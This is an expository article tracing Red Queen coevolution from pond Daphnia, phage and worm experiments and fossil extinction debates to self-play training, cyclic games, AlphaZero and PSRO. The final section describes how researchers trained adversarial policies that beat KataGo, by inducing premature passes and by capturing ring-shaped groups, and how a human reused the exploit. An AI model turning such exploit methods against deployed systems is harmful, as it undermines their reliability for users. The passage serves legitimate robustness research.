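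In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores of mud from a Belgian pond and cut them into slices 2 cm thick. Each slice covered two to four years, and the oldest was at most about 39 years old. They hatched *Daphnia* from the dormant eggs and exposed them to parasites from the same slice, the slice below and the slice above.

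On average, contemporary parasites infected 65% of the hosts, parasites from the past 55% and parasites from the future 57%. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones at 10 of the 13 depths tested and better than future ones at 11. Simple escalation cannot explain why future parasites did worse than contemporary ones. However, the evidence that contemporary parasites infect the most hosts is modest. With both cores combined, the effect of the time shift was borderline significant (P = 0.05). The effect was clear in the first core, from which the team tested three parasite isolates per depth, but not in the second, from which they tested only one per depth.

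Infectivity against contemporary hosts showed no net change over the decades, but more recent parasites produced more spores and reduced their hosts' fertility more. Decaestecker and colleagues suspect that different genes affect infectivity and spore production, which would allow infectivity to cycle while spore production changes steadily.

A University of Basel group found that such fluctuations between hosts and parasites can continue uninterrupted for many millions of years, as reported in AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals 70 Million Years of Host-Parasite Genetic Arms Race* (2024).

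### Bacteria and their viruses

In 2002 Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported very different results for the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage, a virus that infects it. They grew the two together and regularly transferred a sample to fresh medium. As Gandon and colleagues describe, phages from two transfers later, or about 14 bacterial generations, infected more of the bacteria than phages from the same time as the bacteria did, and phages from two transfers earlier infected fewer. Results over such a short interval could not rule out fluctuating selection, but tests over longer intervals also fitted escalation. The bacteria evolved resistance to a wider range of phages, and the phages evolved to infect a wider range of bacteria.

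Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, combined infection tests on the same bacterium and phage with data on a phage gene that affects infectivity. They found that escalation slowed over time, while fluctuating selection continued and became more important. They attribute the change to the growing disadvantages of being a generalist. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a 2025 review, describes the same shift in these two organisms over sixty rounds and finds that short bacteria–phage experiments often produce escalation.

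Laboratory conditions may also favour escalation, because resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness only slightly in rich growth medium. When researchers grew the same bacterium and phage in soil, resistance reduced fitness much more, and selection fluctuated even in the early stages. Outside the laboratory, researchers sampled phages from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees every month for six months. The phages were better at infecting bacteria from the present or the recent past than bacteria from longer ago, whereas under escalation they should have kept the ability to infect the older ones.

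### Worms that mate and worms that fertilise themselves

The kind of coevolution may also affect how organisms reproduce. Mating with another individual can halve a lineage's growth, because males take the place of offspring that could bear young themselves. But mating also mixes genes and produces rare types, which have an advantage when parasites specialise in common ones. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* states that only fluctuating selection, not escalation, favours sex in this way.

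In *Running with the Red Queen*, Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011) tested the idea with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that can kill it within a day. Some worms could reproduce only by fertilising themselves, some only by mating, and some either way. The team treated each kind with a chemical that causes mutations and divided it into five populations. Each population went through three treatments: no *Serratia*, an unchanging strain, and *Serratia* that could evolve. In the last treatment, the researchers bred each new generation of bacteria from those that had killed worms within 24 hours.

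All five self-fertilising worm populations that faced evolving bacteria were extinct within twenty generations. No other population died out during the thirty-generation experiment. Among worms that could either self-fertilise or mate, the share of reproduction by mating rose from 20% to over 70% within eight generations, whether the bacteria were evolving or unchanging. It stayed high against the evolving strain but later fell against the unchanging one, to the level of worms not exposed to the bacteria. Both treatments began with the same strain, so the continued advantage of mating came from the bacteria's evolution.

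The worms that could reproduce either way adapted without gaining a lasting advantage over the bacteria. At the end, they survived the latest bacteria better than their ancestors would have, but their death rate was no lower than their ancestors' had been against the original bacteria. Biologists call such continual adaptation without lasting relative gain *Red Queen dynamics*, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Leigh Van Valen introduced the image in 1973 to describe a hypothesis about extinction, and some authors now use the name only for fluctuating selection. The worms that could reproduce only by mating did gain an advantage, and fewer of them died at the end than at the beginning.

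But parasites do not always favour mating. Masri, Schulte and colleagues (*Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing*, 2013) let the same species of worm coevolve with a different bacterium in two experiments. The proportion of males fell because this parasite harmed them more. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (*High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, 2023) report that only very harmful parasites keep mating common. Morran and colleagues' result therefore depends on a deadly parasite and on enough genetic variation for the worms to respond.

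### Unequal stakes

Predators and prey coevolve in a similar way. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs used the *life-dinner principle* to help explain why one side has an advantage. A rabbit that loses a race against a fox dies, whereas a fox that loses only misses a meal. Slowness therefore reduces a rabbit's number of offspring more than a fox's, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits and tends to keep them ahead. Selection is also uneven between cuckoos and the birds that raise their young. Every cuckoo descends from cuckoos that fooled a host, but many host birds have ancestors that never met a cuckoo. The weaker selection on hosts may explain why they go on feeding cuckoo chicks that look nothing like their own.

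Gandon and colleagues list other possible advantages, besides strong selection, that help a parasite keep close behind its host. These include shorter generations, higher mutation rates and more migration, which brings in new variants.

Dawkins and Krebs describe several possible outcomes of an arms race. One side may drive the other to extinction, as *Serratia* did to the self-fertilising worms. One side may reach its best attainable design and so prevent the other from reaching its own, or both may settle where neither gains by changing. The race may also cycle endlessly.

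### Toxic newts and garter snakes

The rough-skinned newt of western North America has tetrodotoxin in its skin, a poison that blocks the sodium channels nerves and muscles need to work. In some places a single newt contains enough to kill several people. Some populations of the common garter snake can eat these newts because mutations have altered their sodium channels so that the toxin binds less well.

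In 1999 Edmund Brodie III and Edmund Brodie Jr. argued that dangerous prey weaken the life-dinner principle, because the predator risks its life too. A snake that eats too toxic a newt may die. A newt can also survive an attack, because snakes often release newts that are too toxic for them. But the Brodies found that highly resistant snakes tend to crawl more slowly, which probably makes it harder for them to escape their own predators.

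In 2008 Charles Hanifin and the Brodies compared newts' toxicity with snakes' resistance across the region where the two species meet. At more than a third of the sites, the snakes' resistance so far exceeded the newts' toxicity that neither species could currently be driving the other's evolution. A slightly more toxic newt would gain no protection there, and a slightly more resistant snake would gain no extra food. Hanifin and the Brodies suggest that a few mutations with large effects allowed the snakes to escape the arms race, at least temporarily.

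A 2020 study by Michael Hague and colleagues found stronger evidence that newts shaped the evolution of snakes than that snakes shaped the evolution of newts. Snakes' resistance closely followed the toxicity of local newts, as one would expect if the snakes had adapted to them. But the genetic relationships among newt populations predicted the newts' toxicity better than the resistance of local snakes did.

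### When coevolution produces general improvement

The matching-allele and gene-for-gene models suggest that escalation requires a way to beat new opponents without losing to old ones. Even then, it matters how much fitness an organism loses by doing so. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, tested the effect of this loss by growing *P. fluorescens* and its phage in six populations with plenty of nutrients and six with few. They isolated 20 bacteria and 20 phages from each population at each of six time points, then tested all 120 phages from each population against all 120 of its bacteria, for a total of 14,400 tests per population.

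Five of the six well-fed populations escalated, but only two of the six poorly fed ones did. In the well-fed populations, resistant bacteria repeatedly replaced susceptible ones, and phages that could infect them followed. Generalists also evolved in the poorly fed populations, but types with narrower resistance or infectivity often replaced them. In three of the poorly fed populations, the breadth of both resistance and infectivity rose and fell with no overall direction. Specialisation in particular opponents explained less than 1% of the variation, so escalation had given way to cycles in breadth, and matching between particular types of bacteria and phage played little part.

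Earlier tests on the same populations missed this. They used whole populations instead of single clones and showed only that nutrients made escalation faster. A few generalists are enough to give a whole population a broad range, so such tests can miss a decline in the proportion of generalists. The same problem may affect other evidence for escalation that comes from whole populations.

Lopez Pascua and colleagues give two reasons for the effect of nutrients. Plentiful food reduces the fitness penalty of resistance, and it also supports larger populations, so bacteria meet phages more often and benefit more from resistance. In their mathematical model, very high fitness penalties keep both resistance and infectivity as narrow as possible. As the penalties fall, the two sides settle at an intermediate breadth or split into several coexisting types, then begin to cycle, and finally escalate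 to the maximum breadth.

Both sides also need a supply of useful mutations. In early experiments with *Escherichia coli* and various phages, coevolution stopped after half to one and a half cycles, where a full cycle is new resistance followed by a phage that overcomes it. According to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, it stopped each time because the bacteria had evolved resistance that the phages could not overcome. The bacteria had improved against all the phages present, but the bacteria's current objective stopped moving because the phages no longer evolved in response.

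Even successful escalation improves a lineage mainly against the rivals it evolved with. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* notes that generalist bacteria and phages from short experiments are typically weaker than their ancestors. A bacterium that resists every phage in its history may therefore grow more slowly than its ancestor once the phages are gone.

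## Red Queen and Court Jester explanations of changing selection

The laboratory experiments on coevolution covered at most a few hundred generations, and the mud from the Belgian pond records only about four decades. Biologists disagree about what changes selection over millions of years. The "Red Queen" view is that selection changes mainly because of other living things, and the "Court Jester" view is that it changes mainly because of climate, the movement of continents and disasters such as asteroid impacts.

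### Van Valen's law of constant extinction

Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, set out to show that a taxon (a named group such as a species, genus or family) becomes more likely to die out as it ages. According to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (2017), he found that it does not. Several leading journals rejected his paper, so he founded his own journal and published the paper there in 1973.

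Van Valen took many groups of organisms, such as ammonites, and plotted how many of the taxa in each group reached a given age. On a logarithmic scale the points mostly fell on a straight line. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, writes the line as

N(t) = N₀e^(−μt)

Here N₀ is the number of taxa at the start, N(t) is the number that survive to age t, and μ is the extinction rate. Suppose there are 1,000 genera and μ is 0.1 per million years. About 500 genera are left after 6.9 million years, 250 after 13.9 million and 125 after 20.8 million. A genus that has lasted 20 million years has the same even chance as a new one of surviving the next 6.9 million.

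The extinction rate differs between groups. Early trilobites died out about twice as fast as late ones, according to Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010). Van Valen therefore restricted the law to taxa with similar ecology. The law can also hold when extinctions are very uneven over time, because the curves line taxa up by age. A disaster that kills many genera at once is spread across many ages and usually leaves no clear dent in the line.

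### Evolution as a zero-sum game

Van Valen argued that old taxa are no safer from extinction than young ones, despite having had longer to adapt, because their rivals adapt too. In *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980), he illustrated this with a forest. Light that one plant absorbs is lost to all the others, and only one animal, fungus or microbe can get the energy from a given bit of plant matter. He measured a species' fitness by the energy it controls, not by its number of offspring. He hypothesized that when one species gains fitness, the species it interacts with together lose the same amount.

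Suppose five species of tree each absorb 20 units of light. One evolves a wider crown and takes 24, which leaves the others with an average of 19. Then another species evolves a taller trunk and takes some of the light back. After a few million years, all five may look different but still absorb an average of 20 units.

This alone would not make the curves straight, because the weakest species should die out first, leaving older species that are less likely to go extinct. Van Valen's answer, as Occam's Typewriter explains, was that threats come in many kinds, so surviving one does little to protect a species from the next. Some threats may be physical, but he thought the evolution of other species was enough to maintain the pressure.

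The straight lines are weak evidence for this explanation, because droughts and volcanic eruptions that killed species regardless of their age would produce straight lines too.

### Later uses of the name

Biologists also use "Red Queen" for host–parasite cycles and for the advantage of sexual reproduction, but these ideas need separate evidence from Van Valen's claim about extinction. Water fleas and their parasites could keep cycling for millions of years even if old species were much less likely to go extinct than young ones. Likewise, a constant extinction rate would not show that parasites are why animals reproduce sexually.

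### Does extinction risk depend on age?

Van Valen's data included genera and families, but in 1975 the palaeontologist David Raup pointed out that the curves for such groups should bend if species die out at a constant rate. A genus survives as long as any of its species does, and a genus that has lasted a long time has often gained species.

Species are therefore a better test of Van Valen's law. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* (Žliobaitė, 2024) plotted survival curves for species in the six largest orders of fossil mammals, including rodents, carnivores and primates. The curves were close to straight, as the law requires.

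Other animals fit less well, because their risk of extinction sometimes depended on how long they had existed. Among sharks and rays of the last 145 million years, species were more likely to die out in their first four million years than later, according to the University of Zurich's *Young Shark Species More Vulnerable to Extinction*. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports that older insect lineages were at greater risk during the mass extinction about 252 million years ago, but that age had no effect in stable periods. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* finds that older dinosaur species were also at greater risk, but only during the group's final ten million years.

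Older taxa can be safer on average even if no single taxon has become safer. Suppose that in every period, 100 fragile genera each have a 50% chance of dying out and 100 tough genera each have a 10% chance. The average risk starts at 30%. After three periods, about 12 fragile and 73 tough genera remain, so the average risk has fallen to 16%.

Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, tested whether this effect could explain why older genera of marine animals survive better in the fossil record. They gave each simulated genus a fixed toughness. At each of 84 boundaries between geological intervals, they removed as many genera as had actually died out, starting with the weakest. This exaggerated the advantage of old genera, so they added randomness. The model then explained 64% of the variation in survival. Letting toughness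 rise or fall with age barely changed the fit.

The overall extinction risk of marine genera thus depends on age, contrary to Van Valen's law, but there is no sign that risk generally rises or falls as a genus ages. Van Valen would have expected this lack of a trend if rivals cancel out each other's improvements. It would also occur if genera hardly improve at all.

### Objections to the zero-sum explanation

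In *Reining in the Red Queen*, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) argue that Van Valen's explanation fails even where extinction rates are constant. Fossil species often stay the same for hundreds of thousands or millions of years, which is hard to reconcile with continual adaptation. A species' enemies also seldom wipe it out, except on islands and in lakes, because it usually survives somewhere they cannot reach or thrive.

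They also deny that the supply of resources is fixed. Plants and fungi made rock release minerals much faster, burrowing animals bring buried nutrients back up, and phosphate in seawater is now nearly seven times as concentrated as in the first few hundred million years of animal life. Van Valen had accepted that supplies were not strictly constant, but he thought worldwide photosynthesis had stayed within a factor of ten, which was far steadier than his argument needed over ordinary evolutionary time. A sevenfold rise over hundreds of millions of years may make little difference during the lifetime of one species. A more serious problem is that competing species in living communities often increase or decrease together when conditions change, whereas in a zero-sum world one species' loss should be another's gain.

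Vermeij and Roopnarine also built a simple model with three species, each with one trait. A change in one species pushes each of the other two traits up or down. There are six influences with two possible directions each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 games. All three species keep changing in one direction in only three games. In 53 games, every trait either moves back and forth or stays put.

They infer that fewer than 5% of three-species interactions fit the Red Queen, assuming that all 64 games are equally common in nature and that every influence is equally strong. They also count a trait that moves back and forth as not evolving, because it has no long-term trend. But the favoured trait reverses at every step, so other species can keep changing the current objective even when the fossils show no change.

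### The Court Jester

In 2001 Anthony Barnosky proposed the Court Jester hypothesis as a counterpart to the Red Queen, naming it after the fools who were allowed to behave unpredictably at medieval courts. On this view, species rarely evolve, split or die out except in response to unpredictable changes in the physical environment.

Theorists had already asked what evolution would do if the physical environment stayed constant. In a 1984 model by Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith, species could go on adapting to one another indefinitely. Michael Rosenzweig and colleagues replied in 1987 that each species would reach the best available compromise and stop there until something outside disturbed the system. The two views therefore lead to different expectations about fossils:

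| | Red Queen | Court Jester |
|---|---|---|
| While the physical environment is steady | Species continue to evolve and die out | Little happens |
| When the climate changes or continents meet | Some extra change | Many groups change at about the same time |
| Number of species | Levels off, as crowding slows the formation of new species or speeds up extinction | Drifts with the environment |

Researchers do not always separate Red Queen from Court Jester factors in the same way. *Testing the Role of the Red Queen and Court Jester as Drivers* (2018), a study of Apollo butterflies, counts both interactions among species and the butterflies' own life-history traits as Red Queen factors. Under this definition, a result can favor the Red Queen without involving any rival that adapts.

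### Tests in the fossil record

Barnosky's own test used mammals that lived in the northern Rocky Mountains during the Miocene, between about 23 and 5 million years ago. Discover's *The Court Jester and the averaging fallacy* reports that he concluded environmental change fitted the evidence across large parts of a continent and over periods longer than the roughly 100,000-year climate cycles caused by the Earth's orbit. He did not rule out that the Red Queen might operate over smaller areas and shorter times.

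Michael Benton came to a similar view in a 2009 review. According to the University of Bristol's *Evolution*, he argued that competition and predation shape local ecosystems over short periods, while climate, oceans and continental movement shape regional and global patterns over thousands and millions of years.

Planktonic foraminifera, tiny shelled sea creatures, have one of the best fossil records. In 2011 Thomas Ezard and colleagues used about 65 million years of this record to estimate how climate, ecology and the number of existing species affected the formation and extinction of species. The number of existing species affected the formation of new ones more than climate did, but climate had the larger effect on extinction. Shanan Peters, who also tested the Red Queen and Court Jester explanations on foraminifera, told the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2013) that both were right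 but that the two causes "play very different roles". *Decoupling speciation and extinction reveals both abiotic and biotic drivers* finds that neither cause dominated among the ancient relatives of crocodiles, and that the balance varied with how the animals lived.

A larger study seems at first to turn Benton's scheme upside down. Spiridonov and Lovejoy (2022), in *Life rather than climate influences diversity*, analysed the genera of marine animals over the last half billion years. They measured how much temperature, extinction, the origin of new genera and the total number of genera typically changed over intervals of different lengths. Lovejoy and Spiridonov (2024), in *The Fractional MacroEvolution Model*, summarise the relationship as

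typical change ∝ (length of interval)^H

If H is positive, changes build up and the quantity wanders. If H is negative, they increasingly cancel out and the quantity stays near a long-term average. H was about 0.25 for temperature and −0.25 for the rates at which genera appeared and died out. Over an interval 16 times as long, the typical change in temperature therefore doubled, while the typical change in the two rates halved.

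The number of genera drifted, much as temperature does, over intervals of up to about 40 million years, but was steadier over longer ones. Spiridonov and Lovejoy conclude that the environment is the main influence on diversity at timescales shorter than 40 million years, and life itself at longer ones. The evidence for the longer timescales is weaker because half a billion years contains only about a dozen separate spans of 40 million years. The steadier numbers also show that something regulates diversity, but they don't show that it is competition.

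### Why the answer depends on time scale

This result conflicts with Benton's scheme less than it seems to. The marine data have an average resolution of about six million years, so they cannot show the short-term interactions that Benton had in mind. Benton also uses "Red Queen" to mean rivals that change one another's traits, while Spiridonov and Lovejoy use it to mean a limit on the total number of genera.

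Short-term changes in selection can also cancel out in the fossil record. If a parasite makes one type of host common this decade and rare the next, a layer of rock that took 100,000 years to form will record only the average. A slow shift in climate, by contrast, pushes selection in the same direction for long enough to show up in the fossils. Fossil evidence may therefore lead us to underestimate how often other organisms change which traits selection favors.

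Often the two causes cannot be separated, because one works through the other. South America was isolated for more than fifty million years, the Rubin Museum notes, until a land bridge joined it to North America. Vermeij and Roopnarine think that competitors from the north may then have driven some South American mammals extinct. If so, a geological change led to the extinctions by bringing competitors together. A predator can also confine its prey to a small refuge, where a later change in climate drives it extinct. Living things affect the physical environment too, as when plants and burrowing animals alter the conditions under which other species evolve.

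### Internal and external causes in AI training

Developers can separate the two causes more cleanly than palaeontologists can, because they can stop a model from learning. This stops any change in the current objective caused by adapting opponents, but not change caused by new training data or instructions. New data and instructions change the objective only while developers keep supplying them, whereas opponents that adapt to one another can keep changing it without further input. The causes can mix here too, as when developers choose new data because the current model has learned to do something they dislike.

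## Self-play and the opponent-dependent objective

In the chess example, the learner's current objective changed as its opponents learned the defence to the queen attack. In self-play, the learner plays against copies of itself, so its own improvement changes its objective. This sometimes produces steady progress, but the learner can also end up repeating the same cycle of strategies.

### The self-play loop

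Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) use φ(v, w) in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* to measure how well program v does against program w. This can be v's probability of winning minus one half. If v wins 70% of its games against w, φ(v, w) is 0.2 and φ(w, v) is −0.2.

Since φ needs two programs, it cannot by itself tell a developer how to improve one of them. Fixing the opponent w leaves a function of v alone, φ_w(v) = φ(v, w), and this is the current objective of a program that trains against w. The simplest kind of training chooses one w and raises φ_w again and again. Self-play works differently:

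1. Start with any program and call it version 1.
2. Change version 1 until the result, version 2, beats it.
3. Change version 2 until the result beats version 2, and so on.

The function φ is the same throughout, but each step raises a different φ_w, because w is always the latest version.

### Why a fixed opponent stops being useful

Chess ratings show what goes wrong with a fixed opponent. Under Arpad Elo's formula, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

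1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The curve is steepest when the players are equal and flattens as one pulls ahead:

| Lead over the opponent | Expected score | Increase from another 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.4 percentage points |
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.46 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 0.055 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.0056 |

A learner with a lead of 800 points loses about one game in 101. Another 10 points of skill would reduce this to one in 107, a difference that is very hard to detect from game results. The gradient shrinks in the same way, so learning stalls. An opponent that is far too strong causes the same problem, because the learner loses almost every game whatever it does. Self-play keeps the lead close to zero, where a small change in skill has the largest effect on the win rate.

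### Transitive and cyclic games

Self-play relies on the assumption that a program that beats its predecessor is also better in general. Balduzzi and colleagues show when this holds by proving that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a *transitive* game and a *cyclic* one. In a transitive game, every program has a rating f, and the result of v against w is φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). In a cyclic game, each program's results against all possible opponents average zero, so its wins against some are offset by losses against others.

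A program's rating, f(v), is the average of φ(v, w) over all opponents w. The transitive part of φ(v, w) is the difference in ratings, f(v) − f(w), and the cyclic part is the remainder. Suppose there are only three programs. A wins 80% of its games against B, B wins 80% against C, and A and C are evenly matched. If we include each program's even score against itself, A's rating is (0 + 30 + 0)/3 = 10 percentage points, B's is 0 and C's is −10.

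| Pairing | A's or B's margin over 50% | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +30 | +10 | +20 |
| B against C | +30 | +10 | +20 |
| A against C | 0 | +20 | −20 |

The last column is a game of rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins. The division depends on which opponents the average includes. If it included two copies of C, A and B would have equal ratings, even though both would play exactly as before.

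In a transitive game, replacing the opponent only subtracts a different constant from the learner's score, so changes that improve the learner against one opponent improve it against all of them. The current objective changes at every step of self-play, but the favoured trait does not depend on the opponent. In a cyclic game, the favoured trait does depend on the opponent, and a learner may have to give up what it learned against one opponent to beat the next. The claim that training, unlike evolution, has a fixed loss is therefore wrong about the current objective in both kinds of game, but only the cyclic part of a game makes self-play favour first one trait and then another.

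### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the cyclic case with a game in which each program is a point in a disc. If v has coordinates (v₁, v₂) and w has coordinates (w₁, w₂), then

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

For two points at distance 1 from the centre, at angles a and b, this equals sin(b − a). A point beats any point less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to any point less than half a turn clockwise. Each new version must therefore move clockwise to beat its predecessor.

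Suppose that the disc has a radius of 1 and that each version moves 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees, along the edge. Every version beats the one before it by sin(0.1), which is about 0.1. After n steps, the current version's score against the first is sin(0.1n):

| Steps | Score against the first version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 1.00 |
| 31 | 0.04 |
| 32 | −0.06 |
| 47 | −1.00 |
| 62 | −0.08 |
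| 63 | 0.02 |

From step 32 to step 62, the current version loses to the first one, even though every version in between beat its predecessor. At step 63 it has completed a full circle and starts to beat the first version again. Every version has the same average result, zero, against opponents spread evenly over the disc.

A developer could easily miss this because the current version always beats its 31 most recent predecessors. The results of a time-shift experiment that went back no further would look like escalation.

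### Learning and the replicator equation

The learner's path around the disc resembles the cycles of rock, paper and scissors in an evolving population, and for one well-known learning rule, *multiplicative weights*, the mathematics is the same. Under this rule, a learner plays strategy i with probability xᵢ. After each round, it multiplies each xᵢ by e^(ηuᵢ), where uᵢ is the strategy's average payoff against the opponent's current mix and η is the learning rate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

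Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, study what happens when learning is continuous instead of proceeding in steps. Let yᵢ be the total payoff that strategy i would have earned so far. Then xᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ), and because yᵢ grows at the rate uᵢ, differentiating gives

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [uᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼuⱼ]

This is the replicator equation, with the probability of playing a strategy in place of a type's share of the population and the learner's average payoff in place of mean fitness. If two such learners start with the same mix in rock-paper-scissors, they follow the closed loop that the equation gives for three competing types.

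Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a more general result about zero-sum games. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of mixes in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies, the learners do not converge. From almost any starting point, they repeatedly return arbitrarily close to where they started. The result covers a family of learning rules, including one related to gradient descent. Similar circling can make generative adversarial networks hard to train. Only continuous multiplicative weights matches the replicator equation exactly. With finite steps, two identical learners in rock-paper-scissors spiral slowly outwards. The match is also inexact for a neural network, which does not adjust a separate probability for each complete strategy.

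The average of play over time does approach an equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors loop, the logarithm of rock's share r grows at the rate s − p, where s and p are the shares of scissors and paper. After a full loop the logarithm is back at its starting value, so scissors and paper must have had the same average share. The same argument applies to the other two strategies, so all three shares average one third, which is the equilibrium mix.

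### Training against past versions

Some training methods keep old opponents. In *fictitious play*, each new version trains against an even mix of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, plain self-play cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors. Fictitious play also keeps switching, but less and less often, and the overall mix of moves it has played approaches one third each.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) keep a population of programs, calculate a Nash equilibrium among them, train a new program against that equilibrium mix, and add it to the population. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the new program plays paper. In the equilibrium between rock and paper, both players always choose paper, so the next program plays scissors. With all three present, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and nothing can beat it on average. In a transitive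 game, the equilibrium consists of the strongest program alone, so the method becomes ordinary self-play.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that PSRO can stop too early. In the disc game, three evenly spaced points near the centre already contain the equilibrium, but points nearer the edge would take more advantage of an opponent that always played rock. Their variant trains each program in the equilibrium mix only against those in the mix that it beats or draws with. They compared the methods in two games about dividing resources. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player distributes 10 coins over three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game.

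Their variant did best in both games, and the final program from self-play did worst. But when they kept every version that self-play had produced in Colonel Blotto, this population did slightly better than the two standard methods. Self-play had evidently produced useful strategies that later versions stopped using.

Another approach keeps the learner close to a running average of its own past policies. *GARIP* (2026) tested this in the Coin Game, a standard two-player test, by freezing the trained policy and training a new opponent to exploit it. The method scored −11.29 on the paper's measure of exploitability, where lower numbers mean a policy is harder to exploit, compared with 7.83 for a method that kept the learner close to a fixed reference. In Connect Four, new opponents beat the policy from plain self-play about 79% of the time, and further training did not make it harder to exploit.

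### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Plain self-play nevertheless worked extremely well in Go and chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games. It trained for several months, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only through self-play and outperformed the original after 36 hours. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

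These programs use a neural network with two outputs, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program searches through possible continuations, using both outputs to decide which to explore. Training adjusts the move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, and the estimate towards the actual result of the game. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so copying it improves the network, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

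AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier researchers had reported. But the standard sequences of corner moves it played most often changed during training. One was a beginner's opening, which it later replaced with better sequences.

Progress can be more uneven when the two sides have different tasks. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) applied AlphaZero's method to Tablut, an old board game between attackers and defenders. Over 100 rounds of training, the program's overall rating rose by 1,235 points from its random starting point. Up to round 75, it won about 70–80% of games against its past versions, playing either side. By the end, it won 86% as attacker but only 52% as defender. The rules may favour the attacker, or defending may be harder to learn. The past versions it faced probably included ever stronger attackers, so the decline does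 not prove that the program forgot how to defend.

### Games as spinning tops

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose a reason why self-play works better in Go than in the disc game. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. There are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to nearly everyone, so the top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

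The middle can be very wide, meaning that it can contain very long cycles of strategies. For example, four strategies could each use their first moves to signal a different number from 1 to 4, then look up the winner in a shared table and lose on purpose if it is the other player. If the table lists 4 as beating 3, 3 as beating 2, 2 as beating 1 and 1 as beating 4, the strategies form a cycle. In Go, each player can signal about 1,000 bits through the order in which they place stones on their own half of the board, before the result is decided. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, although nobody trying to win would use them.

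Czarnecki and colleagues also looked for the shape in nine real games, including Connect Four, StarCraft II and Go on a 3 × 3 board. For most of them, they created about 1,000 programs by varying how far ahead a standard search looked, and included some that tried to lose. They calculated an equilibrium among all the programs, put the programs that appeared in it on the top level, removed them, and repeated this with the rest. In all nine games, the middle levels contained the most programs.

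Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated learning with a population of fixed size, repeatedly replacing the oldest program with the weakest one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through the same strategies, but above a certain size the population reached the strongest strategies in almost every real game. A single program was enough in a purely transitive game, but no population was large enough in the disc game. They suggest that search and a suitable network let a Go program start high up in the spinning top, where few cycles remain.

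### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

If the top is narrow, the strongest Go programs should rarely lose to much weaker players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Humans cannot compete with it on even terms. The leading professional, Shin Jinseo, received a two-stone handicap and extra time when he played it in 2026, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

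Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but had no special moves. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the finished KataGo and learn little, so they started it against early versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game, and a simple rule against such passes stopped it.

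The second attacker led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. Wang and colleagues call this a "cyclic" attack because of the ring, not because of cycles among strategies. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until a move or so before it lost the group.

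The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones.

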